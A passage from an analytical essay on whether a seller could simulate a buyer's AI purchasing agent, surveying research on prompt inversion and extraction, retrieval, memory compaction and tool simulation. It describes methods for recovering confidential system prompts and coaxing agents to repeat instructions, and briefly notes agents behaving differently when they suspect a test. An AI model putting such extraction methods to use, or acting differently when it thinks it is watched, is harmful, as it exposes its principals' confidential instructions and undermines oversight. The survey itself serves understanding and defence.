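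In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions about a model's architecture and training, two different prompts almost surely produce different final hidden states. Exceptions can be constructed on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical internal representations. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair with the same final hidden state.

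Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses this property to recover the prompt one token at a time. The hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until the computed state matches the observed one, then moves to the next position. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It also recovered every prompt in a set of 50, each 10 tokens long, from compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

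Deployed system prompts can run to thousands of tokens. Recovering the Llama prompts took about 55 seconds per token, so a 1,000-token prompt would take about 15 hours at that rate. The greater obstacle for the seller is access to the hidden states. SIPIT needs them at every position from the run that used the real prompt, and they are on the computer that runs the buyer's agent. Recovering the prompt from the final state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

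**Next-token probabilities.** Some model providers let customers see the probabilities of possible next tokens. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use them in a method called PILS. A model calculates the probabilities for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter hidden state, so a few thousand of them contain the same information as the full list. PILS collects these compressed lists over many generation steps and passes them to a second model, trained on two million instructions, which tries to reconstruct the prompt. Using many steps helps because some parts of a prompt affect the output only later.

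In its best-known result, PILS raised exact recovery of coding requests sent to Llama 2 Chat from 17 to 60 per cent. Two examples in the paper are only 13 and 14 words long. PILS recovered 13 per cent of another set of user requests exactly. On Llama 3 Instruct, a newer model, it recovered 22 per cent of the coding requests and 5 per cent of the other set.

System prompts proved much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues measured recovery with token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. PILS scored 93 on the coding requests but only 34 and 38 on two collections of system prompts. Training on 50 examples from each collection raised those scores to 44 and 51. The researchers suspect that the later stages of a language model's training discourage it from revealing system prompts.

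An agent that negotiates by message normally reveals only its text. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) study an observer who, like the seller, has both the text and the model's weights. They train an encoder to turn the observed replies into an internal representation, which the original model then uses to generate the prompt.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on 500 synthetic system prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat, using eight replies per prompt. It recovered only two of them exactly (0.4 per cent), but the reconstructions scored 94.2 when GPT-4o judged how close they were to the originals. Ye and colleagues attribute the low rate of exact recovery partly to the prompts' length and complexity, since system prompts often specify a role, a tone and a field of knowledge together. Exact recovery averaged 10.4 per cent for user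 prompts, which were generally simpler, and quality tended to fall as prompts grew longer.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, try to recover a prompt from a single reply, without using the target model's weights. They generate text with the target model, reverse the order of its tokens and train a new model to continue the reversed text, so that it learns to work back from a reply to the prompt. They then tune the new model on 400 real prompts. On 100 user prompts of roughly 25 to 30 tokens, they report exact recovery rates of 64.8 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and 17 per cent for Llama-2-7B.

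Suhail and colleagues' "exact" percentages probably measure some partial match. They can't be the share of prompts recovered word for word, because each perfectly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100, so the average token F1 would have to be at least as high as that share. The reported averages are lower, at 63.6 for Qwen and 12 for Llama. The percentages aren't comparable with the other papers' figures, and the experiment used no system prompts.

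| Method | Access needed | Test | Exact recovery | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPIT (Nikolaou and colleagues) | Weights and hidden states at every position | 20-token prompts, GPT-2 Small | 100% | Identical |
| PILS (Nazir and colleagues) | Thousands of next-token probabilities per step | Short coding requests, Llama 2 Chat | 60% | Token F1 of 93 |
| PILS, after further training | The same | System prompts, Llama 2 Chat | Not reported | Token F1 of 44 and 51 |
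| Inverse encoder (Ye and colleagues) | Weights and eight text replies | System prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.4% | Token F1 of 53; judged similarity of 94.2 |
| PTP (Suhail and colleagues) | One text reply and the tokenizer | User prompts of 25–30 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B | Unclear | Token F1 of 64 |

An observer can also try to make an agent repeat its instructions. Chen and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which this succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on commercial systems, but success depends heavily on the model. When Ye and colleagues tried twelve known versions of the approach on their Llama model, none recovered a single system prompt exactly.

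### Whether an approximate prompt is enough

A reconstructed prompt can keep the original's subject but lose one of its requirements. In one of Nazir and colleagues' examples, the original was a request to remove errors from a piece of Python code and make it more readable, but the reconstruction included only the request for readability. In an example from Suhail and colleagues, their method turned a request for a simple trading strategy with code into a request for a brief explanation.

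A reconstruction that loses a condition from the system prompt could be of no benefit to the seller. Suppose two 200-token prompts differ only in the one token that sets the spending limit, at $80 in one and $200 in the other. They share 99.5 per cent of their tokens, yet the agent could respond differently to a price of $90 under each. In the purchasing example, every buyer has a limit, so a reconstruction that correctly reports a cautious purchasing agent with some spending limit would leave the seller's accuracy at 50.9 per cent. Including the amount would raise it to 74.9 per cent.

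A price limit is also one of the details that ordinary outputs are least likely to reveal. Like the self-harm wording in the career agent's prompt, it has no visible effect until something triggers it. An agent with a limit of $80 and one with a limit of $200 may write identical messages about delivery, quality and payment terms. If they do, no method can recover the limit from those messages. Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompts "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce the answer 2.

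The seller could test a guessed prompt by giving it to a copy of the agent and comparing the copy's replies with the real agent's. Chen and colleagues developed a similar test for stolen prompts, which checks whether a suspect's answers are closer to the original's than answers produced under an unrelated prompt. About 25 questions were enough for reliable detection. When both sides used the same model, an answer produced under a paraphrase of the prompt scored higher than one produced under an unrelated prompt about 88 per cent of the time (chance would be 50 per cent).

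That helps confirm the agent's role. But the test treats paraphrases as matches by design, so it would probably also accept a guess with the right role and the wrong limit. It can also wrongly reject a guess. On one task with short answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone reduced the test's success from 98 to 55 per cent, although the task hadn't changed. To check the limit, the seller needs to compare answers to offers near $90.

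If the guess includes every rule that bears on the decision, differences in wording may matter less, at least with stronger models. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) measured how a history of earlier rounds affected agents' favouritism towards their own group, then reworded the task four times. The effect persisted under every wording in the nine stronger models, though the wording could change its size. In GPT-4.1 mini, one plain-prose version reduced the effect from 3.77 to −0.10 on the paper's scale, effectively removing it.

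A classification task showed still less sensitivity to the prompt. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna four variants of a prompt for identifying emotions in text. The model's scores varied about as much between variants as between two runs of the same variant, with standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.009. Labelling an emotion is much simpler than negotiating a purchase, so the result may not apply to negotiation. In the dictator game, by contrast, Gemini gave away far more when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency.

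## Retrieved documents and persistent memory

A seller who has the buyer's exact system prompt still wouldn't know what the buyer's agent looks up before it answers. The buyer may have thousands of documents on parts, suppliers and spending rules, along with notes the agent wrote in earlier sessions. Only a few pages enter the agent's context, and the buyer's software and records determine which ones.

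### How a document reaches the context

Many retrieval systems search by meaning. An embedding model, usually separate from the agent's own model, turns each document or passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An index stores the vectors so that software can search them quickly. When the agent or the harness sends a query, the embedding model turns the query into a vector as well, and the search scores documents by how closely their vectors match it. A common score is cosine similarity, which is highest when the query vector *q* and the document vector *d* point in the same direction:

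*s*(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The search keeps the *k* documents with the highest scores (the top-*k* cut). The harness shortens them if they are too long and inserts them into the context. To end up with the same text, a simulator has to match the buyer's system at every step:

| Step | What the simulator must hold fixed |
|---|---|
| Query | The exact wording, which depends on what the agent had read when it wrote the query |
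| Embedding | The embedding model and its version |
| Index | The documents present at that moment, how the system splits them, and the search method |
| Scoring | The similarity measure and any filters, such as access rights |
| Top-*k* cut | The value of *k* and any minimum score |
| Truncation | The length limit and which part of a long document survives it |
| Insertion | The order, labels and position of the documents in the context |

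The documents are of limited use without these settings. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 100 queries over the same 5,000 documents with three widely used embedding models. Any two models shared only 43 to 54 per cent of their top 50 results. The search methods returned identical results on every run when the researchers controlled the settings, so a simulator with the whole configuration can reproduce this part of the context exactly.

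A current copy of the documents matters too. Suppose the purchasing agent retrieves two documents before it answers the $90 offer, and a colleague has just added a notice about packaging:

| Document | Score | Rank before the notice | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved suppliers | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| Packaging notice (new) | 0.80 | – | 2 |
| Purchasing policy: get a second quote above $85 | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
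| Delivery guide | 0.71 | 3 | 4 |

Before the notice arrived, the agent read the policy and held out for a second quote. Now the policy ranks third and the agent retrieves only two documents, so it doesn't see the policy and accepts $90. The policy is still in the buyer's files, and nobody has changed the system prompt or the weights. A seller simulating the agent with yesterday's documents would wrongly predict that it holds out, and so would a seller using today's documents but retrieving three instead of two.

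Wang and colleagues measured this kind of displacement. They indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries, added about 1,980 more documents and ran the queries again. On average, about 20 per cent of the original top 50 dropped out, while the remaining documents kept their order. One would expect this if the new documents were about as relevant as the old ones, since they made up 20 per cent of the enlarged collection. On the same assumption, a document that ranked second would stay in the top two 0.8² = 64 per cent of the time, because both places would have to go to old documents. A document that ranked first would stay there 1 − 0.2² = 96 per cent of the time. A simulator that uses an out-of-date copy is therefore most likely to be wrong about documents near the cutoff.

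### The same report, pasted in or listed

Many harnesses save a long document to a file and let the agent choose which parts to open, instead of inserting the document into its context. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes the agent's answers. The agents used PHREEQC, a deterministic program that models water chemistry, to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. The researchers selected these from a pool of 200 after checking the answers by running PHREEQC.

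In one condition, the harness pasted PHREEQC's report into the context, keeping only the first and last 50,000 characters of any report longer than 100,000. In the other, it gave the agent a table of contents with line numbers and let it open any lines. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower with the table of contents. GPT-5.2's was 7.9 points lower, but this difference wasn't statistically significant after a correction for testing five models. For Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, accuracy differed by less than one point between the two conditions.

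The loss came largely from which files the agents chose to read. Besides the main report, an agent could have PHREEQC write selected values to a second file, which gave them to more decimal places. With the table of contents, the three GPT models left the main report unopened in 42 to 60 per cent of runs and usually answered from the second file. In one question, the main report gave the correct pH, 2.751, while the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 truncated this to 2.750 and chose the wrong answer.

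Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a simulator's situation. They took GPT-5.2's recorded runs on 131 questions with numerical answers and stopped each one just before the model received its first successful PHREEQC result. They continued each run from the same history and files, either pasting in the report or supplying the table of contents. Over three repeats, the agent was right in 280 of 393 continuations with the pasted report (71.2 per cent) and 243 of 393 with the table of contents (61.8 per cent). The difference was 9.4 points (95 per cent interval 4.6 to 14.5).

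Both versions had the same weights, system prompt, earlier context and files. A simulator that had all of these but guessed wrong about how the report was shown would therefore get the agent's probabilities wrong. The error would average at least 9.4 points per question, and could be larger because gains on some questions may have offset losses on others. Overall accuracy can also hide differences in behaviour. GPT-5.4's accuracy barely changed, yet it skipped the report in 42 per cent of its table-of-contents runs.

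Telling the agent which file to trust almost eliminated the skipping and restored GPT-5.2 to the accuracy it had when the report was pasted in. GPT-5.1 regained only part of the accuracy it had lost. Telling the models to round correctly didn't consistently help either one. Even a seller that obtained every document in the buyer's files would need to know whether the harness pastes them in, lists their headings or offers a search tool, and what the agent is told about them.

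### How agents write and read memory

With persistent memory, the agent also helps write the documents it later reads. Suppose that in March a seller delivers an order late and offers a discount to make up for it. The agent's note might record the delay but not the discount. In July, another session might merge several notes into the line "deliveries unreliable". In October, the agent might open only the file named after the seller, or search its notes and retrieve the top two results. To know what the agent reads in October, a simulator needs to know what was recorded, how the notes were merged, and which ones the agent opened or retrieved.

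Anthropic's developer guide *Memory tool* describes a system of this kind. Claude checks a memory directory before it starts a task, and it can create, read, update and delete files there. Claude calls these operations, but the developer's application carries them out and stores the files wherever the buyer chooses. According to the guide's Chinese edition, *記憶工具*, a later conversation continues from the same memory if the application supplies the same store. A buyer could therefore give a simulator an exact copy of the agent's memory, but a seller can't obtain one from Anthropic's published material.

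Within a long session, compaction also works as a form of memory. OpenAI's *Compaction* explains how a developer can set a threshold, 200,000 tokens in its example, above which OpenAI's server compacts the conversation. As in Codex, the result includes an encrypted item that carries forward earlier state and reasoning. OpenAI doesn't intend people to be able to read it. According to a fuller description quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the service keeps the user's messages word for word and replaces the assistant's messages, tool calls and tool results with the encrypted item. If the buyer's harness passes on the seller's offers as user messages, those offers stay intact, but a rival's quote from a tool call remains only in whatever form the encrypted item preserves, and even the buyer can't read the item to check.

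Some ways of shortening a history are much easier to reproduce. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text once the context passes a set threshold. No model decides what to remove, so a simulator with the full history and the settings could work out exactly what remains.

### Why memory is hard to guess

A summary depends on much more than the latest conversation. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes compaction as a repeated process in which each summary becomes part of the input to the next one. If *M*ₜ is the summary after the *t*-th compaction, *H*ₜ the history since the previous one and *u*ₜ the random draws made while the model writes it, then

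*M*ₜ = *C*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *H*ₜ, *u*ₜ)

where *C* is the model that writes the summary, together with its instructions. The third summary therefore depends on three stretches of history and three sets of random draws. Once a compaction drops a detail, it no longer reaches the model in later steps, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, unless the agent finds it again elsewhere.

Suppose the owner mentioned early on that the part must arrive by Friday, and each compaction has a 90 per cent chance of keeping this detail. After five compactions, the chance that it is still in the context is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. A seller with the complete transcript and the right compaction model could estimate this figure by repeating the process many times. The seller still wouldn't know whether the real agent had the deadline in its context, so it would have to average over both possibilities, as it does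 for an unknown spending limit.

Repeated summaries of the same history differ. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise identical conversations ten times each with the same instructions. They scored how similar the summaries were in meaning, where 1 is identical. For conversations of 4,000 tokens, average similarity ranged from 0.65 to 0.83, depending on the model. At 96,000 tokens, it fell to between 0.47 and 0.62. The summaries also varied in length, and at 96,000 tokens the standard deviation was at least 43 per cent of the average length for every model.

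These models sampled their text at random, so a summariser at temperature zero would probably vary less. A summary with a low similarity score may also still contain the detail that matters for a particular decision. But a simulator that reruns the compaction once and treats the result as the agent's real memory is relying on one sample from a wide range of possible summaries.

### How much memory handling changes outcomes

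In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent continues from a summary of its history. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and interrupted one successful run of each. One of twelve models then compacted the history to about 10 per cent of its length, and the agent resumed with the same files and no more actions than the original run had needed. On average, it completed 56.7 per cent of the tasks. The strict limit on actions or ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the fall, but neither explains the gap between compaction models, which ranged from 46.0 per cent success with Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to 68.5 per cent with Claude Opus 5. A simulator that uses the right agent but the wrong compaction model could therefore predict the wrong outcome.

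The damage depended on where the agent's progress was stored. On search tasks, success fell from 52.9 per cent when the compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6 per cent when it came three-quarters of the way through. On programming tasks, success rose from 64.0 to 86.1 per cent. A programming agent's edits are saved in files that it can read again, whereas a search agent's evidence is mostly in its context.

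In *MEMGYM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a gentler form of compaction and a more direct comparison. For programming tasks, they took a recorded run without compaction and replayed its tool actions to rebuild the files step by step. They stopped where the memory system would first compact the history, after 100 messages or 32,000 tokens. The agent then continued from the same files with new model calls, but with a summary in place of much of its history. Any difference from the original run therefore arose after the compaction.

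| Tasks | Agent's model | Memory method | Success without memory system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Free-text summary | 42.8% | 42.8% |
| Programming | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Free-text summary | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| Programming | GPT-OSS-120B | Free-text summary | 22.3% | 19.1% |
| Customer-service dialogue | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Free-text summary | 50.0% | 58.7% |
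| Customer-service dialogue | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary with fixed fields | 57.6% | 60.1% |
| Web browsing | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Free-text summary | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| Web browsing | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary with fixed fields | 34.3% | 38.6% |

The programming results understate the effect of compaction on the runs it reached, because between 35 and 45 per cent of runs never became long enough to trigger it, and Xu and colleagues counted those as unchanged. For GPT-OSS-120B, the drop of 3.2 points over all tasks corresponds to about 5.8 points among the runs that forked. Sonnet's overall score didn't change, but individual runs may still have ended differently, with newly solved tasks balancing newly failed ones.

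The gains on dialogue and web tasks are less certain. The researchers sampled a separate baseline for each dialogue method, and the two baselines differ by 7.6 points even though neither used a memory system. Chance could therefore account for much of the 8.7-point gain. The largest web gain, 4.3 points, amounts to six tasks out of 140.

Compaction kept roughly 70 per cent of the tokens in *MEMGYM*'s programming runs, compared with about 10 per cent of the text in *CompAct-Bench*, so the two studies' headline figures conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues also suggest that compaction had little effect on programming because the agent can reread saved files to recover what the summary left out.

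When simulating an agent, it would help to know in advance whether a summary changes what the agent does. Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict this. It ranked compactions from unseen programming projects almost perfectly, but did no better than chance overall on unfamiliar memory methods or on web tasks. Most of its training examples of harmful compaction were summaries the researchers had deliberately damaged, so it may have learned mainly to recognise that damage.

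A price negotiation is probably more like search and dialogue than programming. An earlier refusal or a rival's quote may exist only in the context, and if a summary leaves it out, the agent can't recover it from a file unless the harness also saved it elsewhere.

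## Tool outputs and the state of the surrounding world

An agent that makes purchases gets some of the facts it needs only by calling tools, not from its instructions or notes. These include the stock on hand, the money left in this month's budget and a rival's current price. Anyone who runs a copy of the agent has to answer its tool calls, and the obvious source of answers is a log of an earlier run.

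### Why a log runs out

Suppose the seller has a complete log of a session in which the purchasing agent checked its budget, ordered cleaning supplies and then checked the budget again. The seller starts a copy from the same beginning. Because of chance in the sampler, the copy doesn't order the supplies:

| Step | Recorded run | Copy's run | Answer in the log | Correct answer for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
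| 1 | Checks the budget | Checks the budget | $200 | $200 |
| 2 | Orders supplies for $150 | Skips the order | – | – |
| 3 | Checks the budget | Checks the budget | $50 | $200 |
| 4 | Receives the $90 offer | Asks for a rival's price | None | $84 |

The logged answer at step 3 is wrong for the copy, which hasn't spent anything. If the copy reads "$50", it will turn down a $90 part that it could afford. The log has no answer for step 4.

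A log records results only for the environment states and actions that the original run reached. A logged result remains valid if the simulated agent makes the same tool call and nothing that determines the result has changed. Otherwise, the simulator needs the environment state itself or a substitute for it.

In long sessions, small differences between runs often cause the copy to depart from the log. If the copy has a 95 per cent chance of repeating each recorded call, the chance that it is still following the log after 20 calls is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

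### Four ways to supply the state

| Method | What answers the copy's calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The real software, running on a saved copy of the files and databases | Leaves out everything beyond the saved machine, and goes out of date |
| Read-only live access | The real services, with changes blocked | Can't show the effects of the copy's own actions |
| Reconstruction from a trace | Real software, running on files rebuilt from what the trace shows | Has to guess whatever the original agent didn't look at |
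| Tool simulator | A program or language model that imitates the tools | Can return a plausible answer that is false |

A snapshot is the most faithful of these for anything it contains. The copy can read and change files freely, and the real software produces the results. If the simulator has the starting snapshot and the recorded actions, it can also rebuild the state at a later step, as Xu and colleagues did for programming tasks in *MEMGYM*. But a snapshot of the buyer's purchasing system wouldn't include the rival's website or the manager who approves large orders. Also, if the seller loads last week's snapshot but leaves the clock on today's date, a quote that was valid until Friday will appear to have expired.

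Live access avoids most of that ageing and returns answers in their real format. Actions are harder to handle, because the simulator can't let the copy place a real order. It must either refuse the call or return a fake confirmation. If it fakes the confirmation, the next budget query will still return the old figure, because no money has left the account. The simulator could record the fake order and subtract its cost from later budget figures, but it would then be imitating part of the budget system.

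Many services are closed to outsiders. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) test agents on applications such as Slack, Instagram and the office platform Lark. They explain that running the real tools usually requires private user data and considerable work to set up accounts. Privacy and security rules restrict the sharing of such data. The seller likewise can't log in to the buyer's budget system.

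### Rebuilding an environment from a trace

A trace shows only the parts of the environment that the agent touched. If the agent opened forty lines of a file, the trace omits the rest of that file. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for rebuilding the whole starting situation from such fragments. The method is meant to turn real programming sessions into tests in which another agent attempts the same request from the same starting point. Simulating an agent requires a similar reconstruction of its environment.

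The 129 test tasks come from a pool of about 20,000 anonymised sessions from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code. For each task, agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 recover the workspace (the user's files) and the execution environment (the installed software and its settings).

The first agent copies everything the trace shows of the original files into the workspace. It restores the earlier version of any file edited during the recorded session. It leaves out any file created during the session, because otherwise the next agent to attempt the task would start with part of the solution. A second agent fills the gaps. It keeps every observed line fixed and writes the missing parts to fit the file's visible contents and the way other files use it. A third agent downloads public material such as datasets. A fourth checks that the pieces fit together, and human reviewers can send the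 workspace back for more work.

The recovery agent has to work out when each software package was installed. If a package worked in the recorded session before any command installed it, it must have been there from the start. If a command installed it at step 12, the rebuilt environment should lack it until then. The recovery agent therefore maintains two containers (isolated software environments), one holding its current estimate of the starting state and the other following the changes during the session.

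Shi and colleagues have no copy of the user's real machine to compare with the result. Instead, they start the rebuilt environment, run the recorded tool calls in order and compare each new result with the recorded one. A language model acting as judge gives call *t* an agreement score *m*ₜ between 0 and 1, where 1 means identical results. The replay score is the average over the *n* calls that the judge scored:

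replay score = (1/*n*) Σₜ *m*ₜ

Low-scoring calls show where something is wrong. If a command succeeded in the recording but now fails because a file is missing, the recovery agents add the file, restart the environment and run the calls again. They usually have three attempts, after which a person checks the result.

### How good the reconstructions are

In a sample of 100 sessions, 57 needed file recovery. Human reviewers could assess 46 of these workspaces and accepted 38, or 82.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 69.3 to 90.9). If the 11 they could not assess had all failed, the rate would be 67 per cent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some finished task packages lack core files even after a person has checked them.

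The environments were tested on a separate sample of 143 sessions. Ten needed unsupported platforms or hardware and one assessment was incomplete, which left 132. The mean replay score was 0.9175, up from 0.8192 before the repair rounds, and 119 of the 132 scored at least 0.8.

A smaller comparison of 29 environments suggests that the repairs help most where the first version works badly. The environments were split into three groups by their scores after an agent had fixed only the faults that stopped them from starting. With the full procedure, the mean score rose from 0.53 to 0.82 in the worst group and from 0.85 to 0.92 in the middle group, but fell from 0.99 to 0.93 in the best. Some of this pattern is probably regression to the mean. Because the groups were chosen by a noisy first score, the lowest scores would tend to rise and the highest to fall on a second measurement even if the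 extra repairs did nothing. But the rise of 0.29 in the worst group is probably too large for regression to the mean to explain all of it.

A reconstruction that scores 0.9175 may still not be good enough to predict a decision. If eleven of twelve calls match perfectly and the twelfth is completely wrong, the score is 11/12, or about 0.917. In a purchasing session, the twelfth call might be the one that fetches the rival's quote.

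The score is also probably too high, because the recovery agents repair the environment using the same recorded results that the judge then uses to score it. A stricter test would hide some recorded results from the recovery agents and score the environment only on the hidden ones.

Even a perfect replay score is weak evidence about calls that the original agent never made. Suppose the purchasing agent's trace shows that it read the budget file but didn't open its notes on suppliers. Two reconstructions might differ in whether those notes record that the seller once defaulted on an order. Both reproduce every recorded call, so both score 1. But if the copy opens the notes, it may reject the offer in the reconstruction that records the default and accept it in the other. This matters because the simulator rebuilt the environment to answer new questions, which the log alone can't settle.

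The rest of a programming project constrains its unrecorded parts, since a file that other files import must contain the functions they call. That probably makes Shi and colleagues' guesses much better than chance. A supplier's delivery record or a rival's price isn't constrained this way. Shi and colleagues also exclude from their 129 tasks any session that depends on missing private inputs or on services behind a login that they can't reproduce, which would rule out most of what the purchasing agent consults. The seller would also have to obtain a trace first.

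### When a language model answers the calls

A simulator with neither a snapshot nor a trace can use a language model in place of the tools. The model reads the copy's request and writes what the stock system or the supplier's website might return. To stay consistent over a session, it also has to track what each call changes.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could simulate tools under favourable conditions. Each model received the complete state before a tool call, the call itself and the tool's program code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers. The test had 400 calls from 167 small environments, such as a fund management system and a login service.

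| Type of call | Number of calls | Models' accuracy on the resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 100 | 99–100% |
| Changes something | 300 | 10–23% |
| Makes exactly one change | 25 | 36–72% |
| Makes exactly five changes | 50 | 0–4% |

Several models did better on calls with seven changes than on calls with five, because some of the larger calls repeat one simple change many times. Blocking ten consecutive days in a calendar, for example, is easier to predict than five unrelated updates. Letting the models reason before they answered made little difference, and their accuracy was between 19 and 25 per cent on calls that changed something. Most of the seven models already have newer versions, which may do better.

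The scoring is strict, and some of the errors wouldn't matter to a buyer. One call in the test verifies a login code and changes five fields, including the time of verification. Qwen3.5 found all five fields but gave the time as 1774167900.0. The actual time was 1774167865.92, which no model could have known, so its answer was marked wrong. But across the six models analysed, fields of this kind appeared in only 23 to 28 per cent of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so most of those failures had some other cause.

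Some models applied rules that weren't in the code. In one case, a call submitted three valid wildlife sightings. Three models rejected them because of "invalid" latitudes such as 38.75, and another flagged sightings more than eleven days apart as duplicates made within one minute of each other. In a different case, the supplied state listed a task as in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 reported it as already completed. The models seem to have relied on how such software usually behaves, even though they were given the real code and state.

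When a model gets the state wrong, its reply is often still correct. On calls with three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 per cent of the cases where they got the state wrong. For the purchasing agent, the tool simulator might correctly answer "order placed" but fail to reduce the budget. Nothing in that reply reveals the error to the copy, so it surfaces only several steps later, when the copy checks how much it can spend.

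If a tool simulator has a 23 per cent chance of getting each state-changing call exactly right, and its errors are independent, the chance that the state is still exact after three such calls is 0.23³, or about 1 per cent. Many of the errors wouldn't affect the agent's final choice, so the prediction could still be correct. Even so, a simulator should avoid relying on a general-purpose model to track the state where possible.

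### Imitating tools with a program

Instead, a language model can write a program once to imitate the tool, and ordinary software can then run that program and store the state. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang and colleagues first made many calls to the real applications through test accounts. People wrote valid calls, and a language model altered them to produce invalid ones, for example by leaving out a required field or using contradictory settings. A model then wrote Python code that reproduced the recorded behaviour.

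The researchers checked the result against 50 real calls to Lark, of which half had succeeded and half had failed. They compared it with simulators that a model had written from the tools' documentation alone:

| Outcome | Built from real calls | Built from documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Valid calls accepted | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Invalid calls rejected | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Overall agreement with the real tool | 94% | 58% |

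Documentation often leaves out some of a tool's limits and error handling, and the simulators built from it rejected more than half of the valid calls. To simulate the buyer's software, a seller would therefore need more than the manual. It would need access to an account on the same software, though not necessarily the buyer's own.

The 94 per cent figure can't be compared directly with those in *EnvSimBench*, because it counts whether a call succeeded or failed, not whether every field was right. The replies were similar to the real ones but far from identical. They scored 0.74 out of 1 on one measure of shared wording, against 0.21 for the documentation-only version. The sample was also small, at fifty calls to one application.

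Wang and colleagues worked out what state each real call had required and loaded it into the simulator before the test, so that they could test the program's logic without penalising it for missing data. Their result therefore shows that a model can learn from examples how a budget tool works, but not that it can work out how much money is in the buyer's budget.

### Training a model to imitate environments

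*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two models that Alibaba's Qwen researchers trained specifically to imitate environments. The models learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven areas, including command-line terminals, web search, programming and phone apps. At each step, the model reads a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's latest action, then predicts what the agent will see next. The description can include the starting state, such as the installed software and file layout.

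The Qwen researchers report that their models outperform existing leading models at this task, and their training results show that factuality is the hardest part of it. A judge model scored each prediction on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. During the final stage of training the smaller model, factuality improved more than any other score, by 11.3 per cent, but it remained the lowest of the five throughout. A model can learn what a supplier's web page looks like from other suppliers' pages, but it must already have, or be given, today's price on a particular page.

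The seller can make some use of this weakness. *Qwen-AgentWorld* accepts instructions about the environment it simulates. In one example, the researchers told it to simulate a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space, so that installing a large package would fail partway through. A seller could likewise tell a tool simulator to return a rival's quote of $80 in some runs, $88 in others and $95 in the rest, then average over the runs as it does for an unknown spending limit. The simulator would supply realistic replies, and the seller's uncertainty about the quote would stay in its own forecast, where it can see and correct its assumptions.

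### Other people in the environment

The purchasing agent may have to ask a manager for approval or a rival for a quote. Their answers are tool outputs, so the simulator has to imitate these people too.

A simulated environment that is slightly too helpful can distort the forecast. Suppose the agent would accept $90 in 95 per cent of runs if its manager approves, and never otherwise. If the real manager approves 70 per cent of such requests, the agent accepts 66.5 per cent of the time (0.70 × 0.95). A seller who simulates the agent with a manager who always approves would predict 95 per cent, even with the right weights, system prompt and budget.

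People also leave details out of their instructions. Wang and colleagues wrote complete instructions for the tasks in *MCP-Persona*, then removed details that a person would normally omit, such as a colleague's user number, so the agent had to find them in the applications. In one failed run, the agent had to tell a supervisor, Song Ke, about a request for leave, but the instruction didn't specify which application to use. Song Ke's details were in Lark, but the agent sent a message to an invented recipient on WeCom, a different platform.

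A simulated manager that always named the application and the recipient would have hidden this failure. In a negotiation, a real manager might write only "fine, if it gets here in time", and the agent's choice could depend on whether it looks up the deadline, asks another question or goes ahead. The simulator therefore needs to reproduce how the manager writes as well as what the manager would decide.

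### When the copy suspects a simulation

An imitation can also affect the copy's choice by making it suspect that nothing around it is real. An agent that thinks it is being tested might follow its rules more carefully than usual, or might spend more freely because the money isn't real. Kovarik and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that an agent can't distinguish a good enough simulation from reality.

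Let *q* be the chance that the copy suspects a test and *r* the chance that the real agent does. Suppose suspicion is the only relevant difference between them, and let P(test) and P(real) be the chance of acceptance with and without it. The error in the forecast is then

error = (*q* − *r*) × (P(test) − P(real))

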